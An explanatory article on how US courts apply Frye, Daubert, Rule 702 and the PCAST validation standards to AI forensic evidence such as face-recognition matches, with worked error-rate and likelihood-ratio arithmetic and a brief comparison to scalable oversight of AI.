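# Admissibility standards for AI-generated expert evidence and their lessons for AI oversight

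## What does a court decide when it admits expert evidence?

Expert evidence is opinion that a court takes from someone with specialised knowledge, such as a pathologist on the cause of a death or an engineer on why a bridge fell. Courts need such opinions because many cases depend on facts that no judge or juror can work out unaided. Courts are also wary of these opinions, because a listener who could not have reached an opinion is badly placed to notice a mistake in it. Legal systems deal with this partly through rules of admissibility, which determine whether a court may consider an item of evidence. Lawyers designed those rules for human witnesses, but courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union now have to apply them to AI systems that compare faces, interpret DNA samples and write parts of experts' reports. Researchers who supervise advanced AI have a similar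 problem and much less experience in dealing with it.

### Judges, fact-finders and witnesses

The fact-finder, which is the jury if there is one and otherwise the judge, decides what happened. The judge also screens evidence before the fact-finder hears it, which lawyers call gatekeeping. The party offering a piece of evidence, called its proponent, has to show that it is admissible. For example, the prosecution is the proponent if it wants the jury to see a face match. The opponent can object, cross-examine the witness and call witnesses in reply.

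Most witnesses may report only what they saw, heard or did. American federal courts follow the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which Congress enacted in 1975. Under Rule 701, an ordinary witness may give an opinion only if it rests on the witness's own perception, helps the fact-finder and needs no specialised knowledge. For example, a witness may say that a man seemed drunk but may not estimate his blood alcohol. Rule 702 allows opinions based on specialised knowledge from witnesses who qualify as experts by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, because a jury learns very little from raw laboratory data unless someone interprets it.

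Whether a witness must qualify as an expert depends more on the kind of testimony than on the witness's job. The committee notes in the U.S. Code (2023) explain that a witness has to qualify only for testimony of the type that Rule 702 traditionally covers. So a police officer who has known a man for years may be able to testify as an ordinary witness that the man is the person in a video. An officer who reports that software found a resemblance is passing on a different kind of conclusion, because nobody in the courtroom perceived that resemblance.

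In the American system, each side normally chooses, pays and prepares its own experts. A party can consult several and call the one whose opinion suits it, and the court relies on the other side to expose the weaknesses. Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert, whom every party may question, but judges seldom use the power. A court-appointed expert has less reason to favour a side but can still be wrong, and a judge who cannot assess the subject may defer to the expert anyway. In much of continental Europe, the court usually chooses the expert.

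### A program names a suspect

*State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), a unanimous opinion of the New Jersey Supreme Court, describes the investigation into the fatal shooting of Ahmad McPherson on a Jersey City street in June 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage from about two blocks away, recognised a man known as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. An officer loaded the profile photograph into a facial recognition system and recorded "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. But the printouts appear to come from two searches, each with ten candidates. One list had five different photographs of Miles in the top five places, and the other ranked him eighth. A grand jury indicted Miles for murder, although no witness had identified him as the shooter.

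The prosecution says it will not use the match at trial, and the ruling was only about what the prosecution must disclose to the defence. But suppose a prosecutor did want to show a jury the printout.

One issue would be authenticity, meaning whether the item is what its proponent says it is. In Miles's case, the question is whether this sheet is really the result of a search that police ran on that photograph. Even this is uncertain, because the New Jersey State Police found no record of such a request, and the public defender's office told the court that the origin of the results was unclear.

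Reliability is separate from authenticity. It depends on whether the method is sound and whether someone applied it properly in this case, including how often the software picks the wrong person and whether it works on a picture from social media. A printout can be authentic and still be worthless as evidence. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts amendments to those rules, treated machine-learning output as a problem of reliability, not authenticity, in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). The bar for authenticity is also much lower, as the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Under the committee's draft guidance, a party that proves an AI system's output reliable has also done enough to authenticate it. Authenticating the output does not prove that it is reliable.

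Admissibility is close to a yes-or-no ruling by the judge. If the judge admits the printout, the jury still has to decide its weight, which is the degree to which it counts in the decision. The defence could point out that seven faces ranked above Miles's in one of the searches, and the jury could then give the match very little weight or none.

Blurring the line between admissibility and weight is easy, and it moves work from the judge to the jury. A judge who answers every complaint about a method with "that goes to weight" has stopped screening. Furman reports that many courts had been doing roughly this with Rule 702, which is part of why a 2023 amendment spelled out the proponent's burden. The mistake probably does more harm when the "expert" is a machine. A jury can watch a human expert struggle under cross-examination and discount the opinion, but the committee concedes in its draft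 guidance that AI output may be harder to attack in this way.

A court can rule only on evidence that somebody offers, as the Miles case shows. Police can use a face match to find a suspect, build the case from witness testimony and never show the match to a jury. Rege, who had testified as an expert at a Minnesota hearing on facial recognition, defends a similar arrangement in *Why Facial Recognition Deserves a Role in Criminal Investigations*, calling the technology a valuable investigative tool but no "smoking gun". This use can still do considerable harm, because an arrest comes long before any ruling on admissibility. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face matching in recent years.

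Other legal tests apply at that earlier stage. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a suit by a man whom police had jailed over a check fraud. Meredith held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". His ruling concerns grounds for arrest and does not settle whether a jury could hear about a face recognition match.

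### How sure the judge has to be

A judge does not need to be certain that a method works. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the facts on which admissibility depends need proof by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that they are more likely true than not. Since 2023 Rule 702 has stated this standard in its own text, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces reproduces in *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023). The proponent must show that it is more likely than not that:

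- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The last item used to require that the expert had "reliably applied" the methods. It now covers the opinion itself, so an examiner who follows a good procedure may still fail to meet it by claiming more certainty than the procedure supports.

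"More likely than not" describes the judge's conclusion about the method, so a program does not pass merely because it picks the right person 51 per cent of the time. A judge who admits a face match has also not found that the suspect is probably guilty. The fact-finder decides guilt on all the evidence, and in a criminal trial the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. American courts use two main tests, *Frye* and *Daubert*, to decide whether a method is reliable.

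Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is genuine. The judge does not have to believe that it is. An officer who testifies "I ran this search and this is what came out" will usually have met this standard.

The text of Rule 104(a), the general rule on admissibility, still does not state the preponderance standard. Furman reports that in May 2026 the committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on adding it. The change would matter because a burden of proof is most important when information is missing. If nobody has measured how the software performs on photographs like the one police used, a prosecutor who offers the match should fail, because the defence does not have to prove the program unreliable. If courts weaken the burden, or treat it as a matter of weight, the same gap starts to favour the party offering the evidence.

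### Four ways AI enters a case

The face-matching example can be varied to show where AI turns up and which legal question follows.

1. **An expert relies on an AI tool.** A facial examiner runs the program, studies the candidates and testifies that two photographs show the same man. Rule 702 applies to the examiner's opinion, so the judge has to decide whether it was sound to rely on the program.

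2. **A party offers AI output with no expert.** The witness is an officer who, in Furman's phrase, merely "pressed the button" and cannot explain the system. Here it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies at all, a gap that a proposed Rule 707 would fill. The rule against hearsay (broadly, using statements made outside court to prove what they assert) probably does not help either. Its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

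3. **An expert or a lawyer drafts with a chatbot.** If the examiner has a chatbot write the reasoning in a report, the court needs to know whether the opinion is still the examiner's own and whether its contents are true. A lawyer's written argument is not evidence, so admissibility does not arise. What matters there is whether the lawyer checked the document before signing it.

4. **A party offers a fabricated recording as genuine.** Someone generates a video of the suspect at the scene and presents it as security footage. This raises authenticity, and with it the worry that Rule 901's low bar suits an age when convincing fakes were hard to make.

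Furman's committee names only two evidentiary problems, openly acknowledged AI output and deepfakes. It does not list drafting with a chatbot, which courts have mostly handled through the duties that experts and lawyers already owe them. The categories can overlap. If an expert fails to catch a measurement that a chatbot invented, the expert has breached a duty and the evidence is also defective.

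### Why a trained model can be wrong without any warning

Developers build face recognition software by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, rather than by writing out rules for recognising a face. They run the network on huge numbers of photographs, and a training procedure gradually changes the values until pictures of the same person produce similar outputs and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The trained network converts any photograph into a list of numbers. To search a database, the software computes the list for the new image (the "probe"), scores how close it is to the list for each stored photograph, and sorts the scores.

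A sorted list always has someone at the top, even if the right person is not in the database, and the printout does not necessarily show that he is missing. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in the Miles case, told the court that these systems find similarities and "do not find a match". He added that the scores carry no statistical degree of confidence in the usual sense, and that police may set the threshold low to fill the list of candidates. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, pointed out in another brief that if the man in the Instagram picture was not in the database, the search was bound to miss him.

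Some arithmetic shows how a good program can still mislead. Take an invented false positive rate (the share of true non-matches that the software wrongly reports as matches) of 1 in 100,000, and a database of a million people. The expected number of innocent people above the threshold is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 10.$$

Even if the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, he is one of about eleven people it flags. A match without other evidence is therefore probably wrong, despite the low error rate.

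Chatbots run on language models, which are also neural networks. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training makes the results fluent and often correct, but a probable continuation can still be false. Unless the system looks up a source and checks it, it can produce a reference to a nonexistent case in the same confident form as a reference to a real one. False content that a model presents as fact, such as an invented source, is called a hallucination. Human experts also make confident mistakes, but a court can at least ask them where a citation came from and expect them to remember looking it up.

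### Relying on reasoning one could not have produced

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people, often with AI help, judge AI work they could not reliably judge alone. If a model writes a long computer program or a mathematical proof that its supervisor cannot follow, the supervisor might ask a second model to look for errors, have two models argue opposite sides, or break the work into pieces small enough to check. The methods are called "scalable" because researchers hope they will keep working as models become more capable than the people checking them.

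Much like the supervisor, a judge ruling on a face match has to rely on reasoning they could not have produced, and reading it more carefully will not make up for that. The judge cannot redo the network's calculations and would learn little from seeing them. But the judge can find out how often the program has been wrong on similar photographs, who ran the search, which other faces it returned, and what an expert for the other side thinks of the result.

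## How do the Frye and Daubert tests judge a method?

A judge who cannot assess a method directly can ask whether specialists trust it or look at how it performed in tests. The first approach is named after *Frye*, a 1923 murder appeal, and several large US states still follow it. Federal courts and most states now use the second, which the Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993).

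To compare the tests, suppose a company sells an AI tool that estimates the age of a bruise from a photograph. Forensic nurses like it, and hundreds of hospitals have bought it. The company reports that its estimates were within twelve hours of the true age for 90 per cent of 2,000 test photographs. It has not released the photographs or the software, and nobody else has tested the tool. A prosecutor wants a nurse to testify, based on the tool's estimate, that a child's bruise dates from Tuesday evening, when the defendant was alone with the child.

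### Frye and the choice of a field

James Frye was on trial for murder in Washington. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) reports that he had retracted a confession. He wanted the jury to hear that he had passed a lie detector test, in which the psychologist William Moulton Marston took his blood pressure while questioning him. Justice Van Orsdel described the test's theory in the D.C. Circuit's *Frye v. United States* (1923) as being that telling the truth takes no effort, but lying takes a conscious effort, which acts through the nervous system to raise systolic blood pressure (the peak at each heartbeat). The trial judge excluded the result, and the jury convicted Frye.

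The appeal court upheld the conviction in a 669-word opinion, according to *On Evidence*, a history of the case. It held that the principle behind an expert's conclusion must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". It found that Marston's test did not yet have that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. The court did not discuss how often the test caught liars or accused honest people.

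The *Frye* test is attractive for a judge with no scientific training, who only has to find out what scientists think. But it excludes a sound new method until the profession accepts it. A bigger problem for the bruise tool is deciding whose opinion counts. If the field is the nurses who use the tool, they accept it. If it is forensic pathologists, or researchers who evaluate medical imaging software, most of them may never have looked at it. The *Frye* court consulted disciplines broader than lie detection but gave no rule for choosing them, and that choice can decide whether the tool is admitted before anyone has discussed the tool itself.

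Singh and Devi (2026) argue in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* that forensic AI has no single field with an agreed view, and that a model's popularity does not amount to scientific acceptance. New York's wording of the Frye test helps a little here. According to Aguiar and DiLeo's *An Analysis of the Frye Standard*, judges there ask whether an accepted technique, properly performed, produces results that scientists generally accept as reliable. A model's sales to hospitals would not show that scientists accept its results.

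### The five Daubert factors

In *Daubert*, two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies, none of which found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the data. The lower courts excluded their testimony under *Frye*. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced *Frye* in federal courts, and that a judge must instead make sure that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. It suggested five factors to consider, which the committee notes in the U.S. Code call a "non-exclusive checklist".

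The judge first asks whether a test could show the method to be wrong, and whether anyone has tried one. Estimates of bruise age are easy to test in principle, because researchers can photograph injuries that happened at a known time and compare the estimates with the true ages. The company has done this, which counts somewhat in the method's favor. But it chose the photographs itself and hasn't released them, so nobody else can check whether they resemble this child's skin, this part of the body or the light in this hospital.

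Peer review and publication put a method before people who have a reason to look for its faults. The bruise tool has had neither, and Singh and Devi point out that trade secrecy often limits review of commercial forensic software. This factor is weaker evidence than it sounds, since reviewers normally read a paper without repeating the work. A sound method can also go unreviewed because it is too obscure to interest other scientists.

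The judge also considers the known or potential rate of error. The company reports that the tool's estimates fall outside its twelve-hour margin one time in ten. The Supreme Court set no maximum, so the judge has to decide whether that rate is low enough for the claim the witness wants to make.

An error rate only carries over to a new case if people use the method in the same way, which is why the Court also told judges to consider whether standards control its operation. For the bruise tool, these might specify the lighting, a colour card in the frame, the software version and when an estimate is too uncertain to report. Without them, two nurses could photograph the same bruise under different lamps and get different dates.

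Daubert keeps general acceptance as its last factor. Acceptance can count for or against a method, but a method can pass without it. Acceptance does not help if the whole discipline is unsound. The Supreme Court later gave the example of astrology, whose principles astrologers generally accept.

No single factor is decisive, and courts have added others. The committee notes mention whether the expert considered obvious alternative explanations, and whether the opinion grew out of research done independently of the lawsuit. The second factor counted against the families in *Daubert*. After they persuaded the Supreme Court to reject the *Frye* test, their case went back to the appeal court, which noted that their experts had not studied the drug's effect on birth defects before the families hired them. It excluded the experts' testimony again in 1995, and the families lost.

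### The gap between the data and the opinion

*Daubert* required judges to examine an expert's methods and leave the conclusions alone, but that division did not last long. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed his disease on PCBs, chemicals found in the transformers he repaired. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the studies behind his experts' opinions. Some involved infant mice that developed a different cancer after researchers injected massive doses into their abdomens or stomachs. Joiner was an adult with far less exposure. His experts also relied on four studies of exposed people, but the researchers in two had declined to link PCBs to lung cancer, the third did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

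The Court accepted that experts commonly extrapolate from data. But it held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, and that the expert's own word is not enough to connect the two.

Such a gap would be enough to exclude the nurse's testimony even if the bruise tool were excellent. An estimate accurate to within twelve hours on either side covers a whole day, so it cannot distinguish Tuesday evening from Tuesday morning, however good the photographs were.

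Justice Stevens disagreed with this part of *Joiner*. The experts had weighed all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, while the trial judge had rejected the studies one at a time. Stevens asked why a judge should keep qualified experts who use an acceptable method from testifying to the jury just because the judge finds their conclusion weak. His objection is fair because several inconclusive studies can add up to decent evidence. It helps the nurse less, because the nurse has a single study and an opinion more precise than that study allows.

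*Joiner* also held that an appeal court may overturn a ruling on expert evidence only for abuse of discretion, meaning that the ruling was unreasonable and not just one the appeal court would have made differently. Stevens noted that the Court never said admitting Joiner's experts would have been wrong. So two trial judges could rule oppositely on the same bruise tool, and both rulings could be upheld on appeal.

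### Experts who rely on experience

The nurse could not avoid the *Daubert* factors by saying that she was using clinical judgment, not science. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999). Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had spent ten years at Michelin, wanted to testify that a defect had caused a minivan's tyre to blow out. He inspected tyres by sight and touch for four signs of abuse, such as extra wear on the shoulder. If he found fewer than two signs, and no other, rarer cause, he blamed a defect.

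This tyre was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures and showed each of the four signs to some degree. Carlson dismissed this as insignificant, yet he could not say whether the tyre had travelled more than 10,000 miles, or even more than 50,000. The Court thought the trial judge could reasonably doubt that his inspection could interpret tiny differences in wear when it could not tell a fairly new tyre from an old one.

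The justices held that a judge's gatekeeping duty covers every kind of expert, and that the judge may use whichever *Daubert* factors suit the field. They did not doubt that engineers can often recognise an abused tyre, but focused on whether Carlson's approach could establish why this one failed. By the same reasoning, a court assessing an AI tool would also need evidence that the tool can answer the specific question in the case, beyond a general accuracy figure.

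### What Rule 702 requires now

The original Rule 702 was a single sentence about qualified witnesses whose knowledge would help the judge or jury. An amendment in 2000 added the reliability requirements to the text, and another in 2023 added the burden of proof. The nurse's testimony would now have to satisfy all four parts of the rule.

- **702(a), help for the fact-finder.** This is easy, since jurors cannot date a bruise themselves. The committee notes also criticise courts that demand testimony which will "appreciably" help, because the rule sets no such hurdle.
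- **702(b), sufficient facts or data.** The committee describes this as a matter of quantity. One blurred photograph may be too little. If the judge finds the basis sufficient, the fact that the nurse overlooked some study affects only weight.
- **702(c), reliable principles and methods.** The *Daubert* factors mostly belong here, and this is where the lack of independent testing hurts.
- **702(d), an opinion that reflects a reliable application.** The nurse might be allowed a range of dates, but "Tuesday evening" goes too far.

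The 2023 rewording of part (d) extended it from the expert's procedure to the opinion itself, and it reflects a dispute about forensic science. In Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider recalls that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic testimony for the President's science advisers, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" as an excuse to publish standards for such testimony in a committee note. It could not, because a note has to explain a real change in the text. But the note to the 2023 amendment advises forensic experts not to claim total certainty for subjective methods, and tells judges to get an estimate of the error rate where possible.

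The committee first proposed the phrase "preponderance of the evidence" for the burden of proof. Bloomberg Law's *'More Likely Than Not,' New Rule 702 Nearing Approval* describes the objections, including some lawyers' concern that the phrase would stop judges from considering inadmissible material when they screen an expert. The committee substituted "more likely than not", which it considered equivalent. Under either phrase, the prosecutor need only show that the nurse's opinion is reliable, a lower bar than showing that it is correct.

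### Which states still use Frye

The largest states that still use *Frye* are California, New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Washington. Minnesota also uses it. All six are listed in Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Admissibility of Expert Testimony Chart* (2018, updated March 2026). The chart's introduction also names Maryland and New Jersey, but that is out of date. Maryland's highest court switched to *Daubert* in 2020, as The Daily Record reported in *Md. high court adopts new standard for scientific testimony* (2020). New Jersey's highest court adopted the *Daubert* factors for civil cases in 2018 and for criminal cases in 2023, so those factors would apply if a prosecutor offered the face match against Tybear Miles.

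States that use the same test can apply it differently. California's version of *Frye*, known as *Kelly-Frye*, applies to novel scientific techniques and also requires proof that the expert followed correct procedures in the case at hand. Missouri uses the federal approach, and its Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the state's rules are identical to Rule 702, according to the page on *Hanshaw v. Crown Equipment Corp* from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief in the case.

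Lawyers do not even agree on which test is stricter. Florida's Supreme Court rejected *Daubert* in 2018, and JD Supra's *Florida Supreme Court Rejects Daubert* reports that the majority thought it the more lenient test, because it does not require general acceptance. The same court adopted *Daubert* in May 2019. Holland & Knight's *Florida Supreme Court Adopts Daubert Standard for Admission of Expert Testimony* describes the change as replacing a "more lenient" *Frye*. Each description fits some methods, as the bruise tool shows if its circumstances change:

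| | Specialists accept the tool | Specialists do not yet accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent tests show few errors** | Both tests probably admit it | *Frye* excludes it; *Daubert* probably admits it |
| **Only the maker has tested it** | *Frye* probably admits it; *Daubert* probably excludes it | Both tests probably exclude it |

The actual tool falls somewhere in the bottom row. Under *Frye*, its admission depends on whether the judge counts the nurses as the relevant specialists. Under *Daubert*, the nurses' enthusiasm is only one of five factors, and the prosecutor has little evidence on the other four.

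Federal judges may still give general acceptance more weight than this suggests. In July 2026 the federal appeal court in New York partly reversed the exclusion of experts who linked acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy to autism and ADHD. According to Courthouse News Service's *Prenatal exposure to acetaminophen* (2026), the court said that judges should allow testimony when an expert reliably applies a generally accepted technique. Reason's *The Second Circuit's Problematic Rule 702 Analysis in its Recent Tylenol Decision* (2026) criticized the ruling within a week. If other courts treat general acceptance and reliable application as enough, evidence from a popular tool will be easier to admit under *Daubert* than the table implies.

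### Does the choice of test change results?

The available evidence, most of it old, suggests that the choice between *Frye* and *Daubert* matters less than one might expect. In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon (2005) studied how often defendants moved lawsuits from state courts to federal ones, where judges always apply *Daubert*. If *Daubert* were much tougher on plaintiffs' experts, defendants in *Frye* states should move their cases more often. Cheng and Yoon compared New York, which kept *Frye*, with Connecticut, which had adopted *Daubert* in 1997, and then looked at states across the country. They found no significant effect. However, the study covers only injury claims, and it measures what defence lawyers did rather than how judges ruled.

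Studies of rulings have found different patterns in criminal and civil cases. Jennifer Groscup and colleagues (2002) coded 693 appeal decisions in criminal cases and found that the rate at which courts admitted experts did not change significantly after *Daubert*. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill (2001) examined 399 opinions in federal civil cases for the research institute RAND and found that judges rejected a growing share of the challenged evidence for several years after *Daubert*, before the share fell. Written opinions are a skewed sample, since judges issue many rulings without one. But a difference between civil and criminal cases would make sense, because a drug company can pay for a thorough attack on an expert and most criminal defendants cannot.

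Courts seldom exclude expert testimony. The committee called exclusion "the exception rather than the rule" in 2000, and Cruz (2023) likewise finds that courts admit experts more often than they reject them.

### Can judges evaluate science at all?

Chief Justice Rehnquist said in *Daubert* itself that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and he doubted that Congress had wanted judges to become amateur scientists. *The Future of Expert Scientific Evidence in California* (Polizzi, 2017) objects that *Daubert* has judges weighing the credibility of witnesses, which is the jury's job.

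*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) supports Rehnquist's concern. In interviews with 400 state trial judges, most supported the gatekeeping role, but only 4 per cent showed a clear understanding of error rates and about 5 per cent of falsifiability. Interviews are a harsh test, since a judge with a real case would have briefs from both sides. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a rule under which judges should consider error rates.

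The usual reply is that judges can check whether someone has done science without doing it themselves. They can ask who tested the method, on how many cases, and what went wrong. The judge in *Kumho Tire* could see without engineering training that Carlson was unable to estimate a tyre's mileage. In a separate opinion in *Joiner*, Justice Breyer conceded that judges are not scientists but listed ways to get help, including hearings where the judge questions the experts, specially trained law clerks and court-appointed experts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had suggested to the Court that scientific organisations could recommend suitable experts.

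This reply is more convincing when tests are missing than when they are badly done. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges a description of an expert's study for a harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made little difference to whether the judges would admit the testimony. In the bruise case, any judge can see that nobody outside the company has tested the tool. If the company had paid a university to test it on badly chosen photographs, many judges would probably need an expert to spot the problem.

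## What counts as proof that a forensic method works?

Judges who struggle to spot a badly designed study need a description of a good one. The best-known description for forensic science came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers that advised President Obama. In 2015 Obama asked the panel what else scientists could do to make sure forensic evidence was valid. By then, DNA tests had cleared hundreds of convicted people, many of whom had been convicted partly because experts overstated what a matching hair, bullet or bite mark showed.

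PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) deals with "feature comparison", in which an examiner decides whether two samples come from the same source. A typical pair is a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene and a clean one from a suspect. Comparing two faces or two voices is the same kind of task, so PCAST's standards apply fairly directly to AI tools that do it.

### Validity in principle and in the case at hand

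PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has *foundational validity* if studies show that examiners repeat their own results, agree with one another, and are right often enough for the intended use. *Validity as applied* means that the examiner in a particular case can use the method reliably and did so. PCAST meant the two kinds to correspond to parts (c) and (d) of Rule 702. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for federal judges, gives an example in which the first doesn't establish the second. Fingerprint comparison may be sound and the examiner well qualified, but if the print in the case is more smudged than any in the studies, nobody knows how well the method works on it.

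How to establish a method's foundational validity depends on how much judgment the method involves. With DNA from a single person, scientists can check each laboratory step separately because the protocol defines it precisely. A fingerprint examiner, however, decides which features to use, how much a difference matters and when two prints are similar enough. These decisions happen in the examiner's head, so PCAST treated the examiner as a black box. In a black-box study, researchers give many examiners many pairs of samples whose sources the researchers know, then count the wrong answers. This measures how often examiners are right but doesn't show how they reach their conclusions.

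A neural network counts as an "objective" method under PCAST's definition because it does the same calculation every time. But nobody can check its steps one by one for accuracy, so it needs black-box testing as much as a human examiner does.

PCAST also set conditions for a validation study:

- The samples are numerous and resemble those in real cases.
- Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the answers.
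- The researchers fix the design and analysis in advance.
- People with no stake in the result run or oversee the study.
- Other scientists can see the data and software.
- Separate groups reach similar results.

The company's own study of the bruise tool would fail at least the last three.

PCAST held that experience cannot replace such a study, because examiners rarely learn the right answer in real cases. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in 11 million. The witness had divided the one mistake the bureau knew of by the 11 million identifications it had made over 11 years, which assumes that every mistake came to light.

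### How often fingerprint examiners are wrong

By 2016 PCAST had found only two black-box studies designed to measure the accuracy of fingerprint comparison. FBI scientists and their collaborators published one in 2011. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of fingerprints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, they searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close lookalikes. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 conclusive judgments on non-matching pairs, or 0.17 per cent.

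The Miami-Dade police ran the other study and got a much worse result, 42 false matches in 995 conclusive judgments, or 4.2 per cent. The non-matching pairs in this study should have been easier to tell apart, because the researchers had not searched a large database for lookalikes.

PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper end of the plausible range for the error rate, which was 1 in 306 in the FBI study and 1 in 18 in the Miami-Dade study. The Miami-Dade researchers suspected that 35 of their 42 errors were clerical, and excluding those would lower the upper bound to 1 in 73. PCAST still counted them, because researchers should not drop errors after seeing the results and because a clerical error can also convict an innocent person.

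The newest figures are closer to the FBI's. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, collected 14,224 responses from 156 examiners, using lookalikes from the FBI's current, larger database. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.2 per cent of responses to non-matching pairs. One participant made most of those errors, so the average is a poor guide to any particular examiner's error rate.

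No two examiners in that study made the same false match, which suggests that an independent second check would catch many of them. The Justice Department had gone further and proposed to PCAST multiplying two examiners' error rates, which would turn 1 in 300 into 1 in 90,000. PCAST objected that both examiners may misjudge the same difficult print. The 2025 data partly support this objection, since a second examiner repeated 15 per cent of the errors in which the first had wrongly ruled out a true match.

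### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a company tests a face-matching program on 300 pairs of different people and it makes no false matches. The company cannot claim an error rate of zero. If the true false positive rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of no errors in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a perfect score would happen only one time in twenty:

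$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 tests the limit is 1 per cent. If police search 10,000 faces and the culprit is not among them, the test results are compatible with up to $10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$ false matches. The true number may well be far lower, but the company has not shown that it is.

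The formula also gives the number of error-free tests needed to support a claimed error rate. The face-search example earlier assumed a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, which a company would need about 300,000 such tests to support. The approximation is less accurate for very small studies. For 10 tests with no errors, $3/n$ gives 30 per cent, while PCAST's exact figure is 26 per cent.

All of this depends on the tests being independent. Three hundred pairs made from photographs of the same twenty people, in the same light, provide much weaker evidence than 300 independent tests.

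### How much a match means

The false positive rate is only half of what a jury needs. The other half is sensitivity, the share of true matches that the method finds. Dividing sensitivity by the false positive rate gives a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{same person})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{different people})}.$$

If the program finds 90 per cent of true matches and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the ratio is 90. The program is 90 times as likely to report a match when the two photographs show the same person as when they show different people.

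The odds that the suspect is the culprit equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before the match. A ratio of 90 therefore gives odds of 90 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent, only if other evidence had already made the odds even. But suppose police found the suspect by searching 10,000 people, one of whom is the culprit, with nothing else to tell them apart. The odds started at 1 to 9,999, and the match raises them to 90 to 9,999, a probability of less than 1 per cent.

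The prosecutor's fallacy is confusing the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a matching person is innocent. The FBI study's false positive rate of 0.1 per cent describes how often examiners declared a match when comparing prints from different people. Even the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, misinterprets this rate, saying that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they declared a match. The share of declared matches that were wrong also depends on how many of the pairs truly matched.

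Some software reports a likelihood ratio for each comparison, based, for example, on how similar two voices are and how common their shared features are. These ratios need testing for calibration as well as accuracy. In a calibrated program, a ratio of 1,000 turns up a thousand times as often for pairs from the same person as for pairs from different people. A program can rank pairs perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If all its ratios are 100 times too high, the ranking does not change, but the jury hears 10,000 when it should hear 100.

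Calibration limits how often a program can give misleading results. A calibrated program gives a ratio of $k$ or more to at most $1/k$ of pairs from different people, because each such value must be at least $k$ times as common among pairs from the same person. Researchers can therefore catch large exaggerations by testing the program on many pairs from different people. But by the $3/n$ rule, directly supporting ratios around a million would take about three million such pairs, so a court should probably be wary of very large ratios that rest mostly on a model's assumptions.

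### How to count "inconclusive"

Examiners can also call a comparison inconclusive, and the error rate depends on how researchers count those results. PCAST imagined a method that, in 1,000 tests, gives 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no correct answers. Its false positive rate is 1 per cent of all tests but 100 per cent of the tests that reached a conclusion. PCAST preferred the second calculation for juries, because prosecutors normally present a conclusion.

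Counting inconclusive answers in the denominator has only a moderate effect on the false-match rate for fingerprints, lowering the Miami-Dade figure from 4.2 to 3.0 per cent. The effect is much larger for true matches. In the 2025 study, examiners identified 62.6 per cent of matching pairs, wrongly excluded 4.2 per cent, and judged the rest inconclusive or too poor to use. If only definite answers are counted, they identified 94 per cent.

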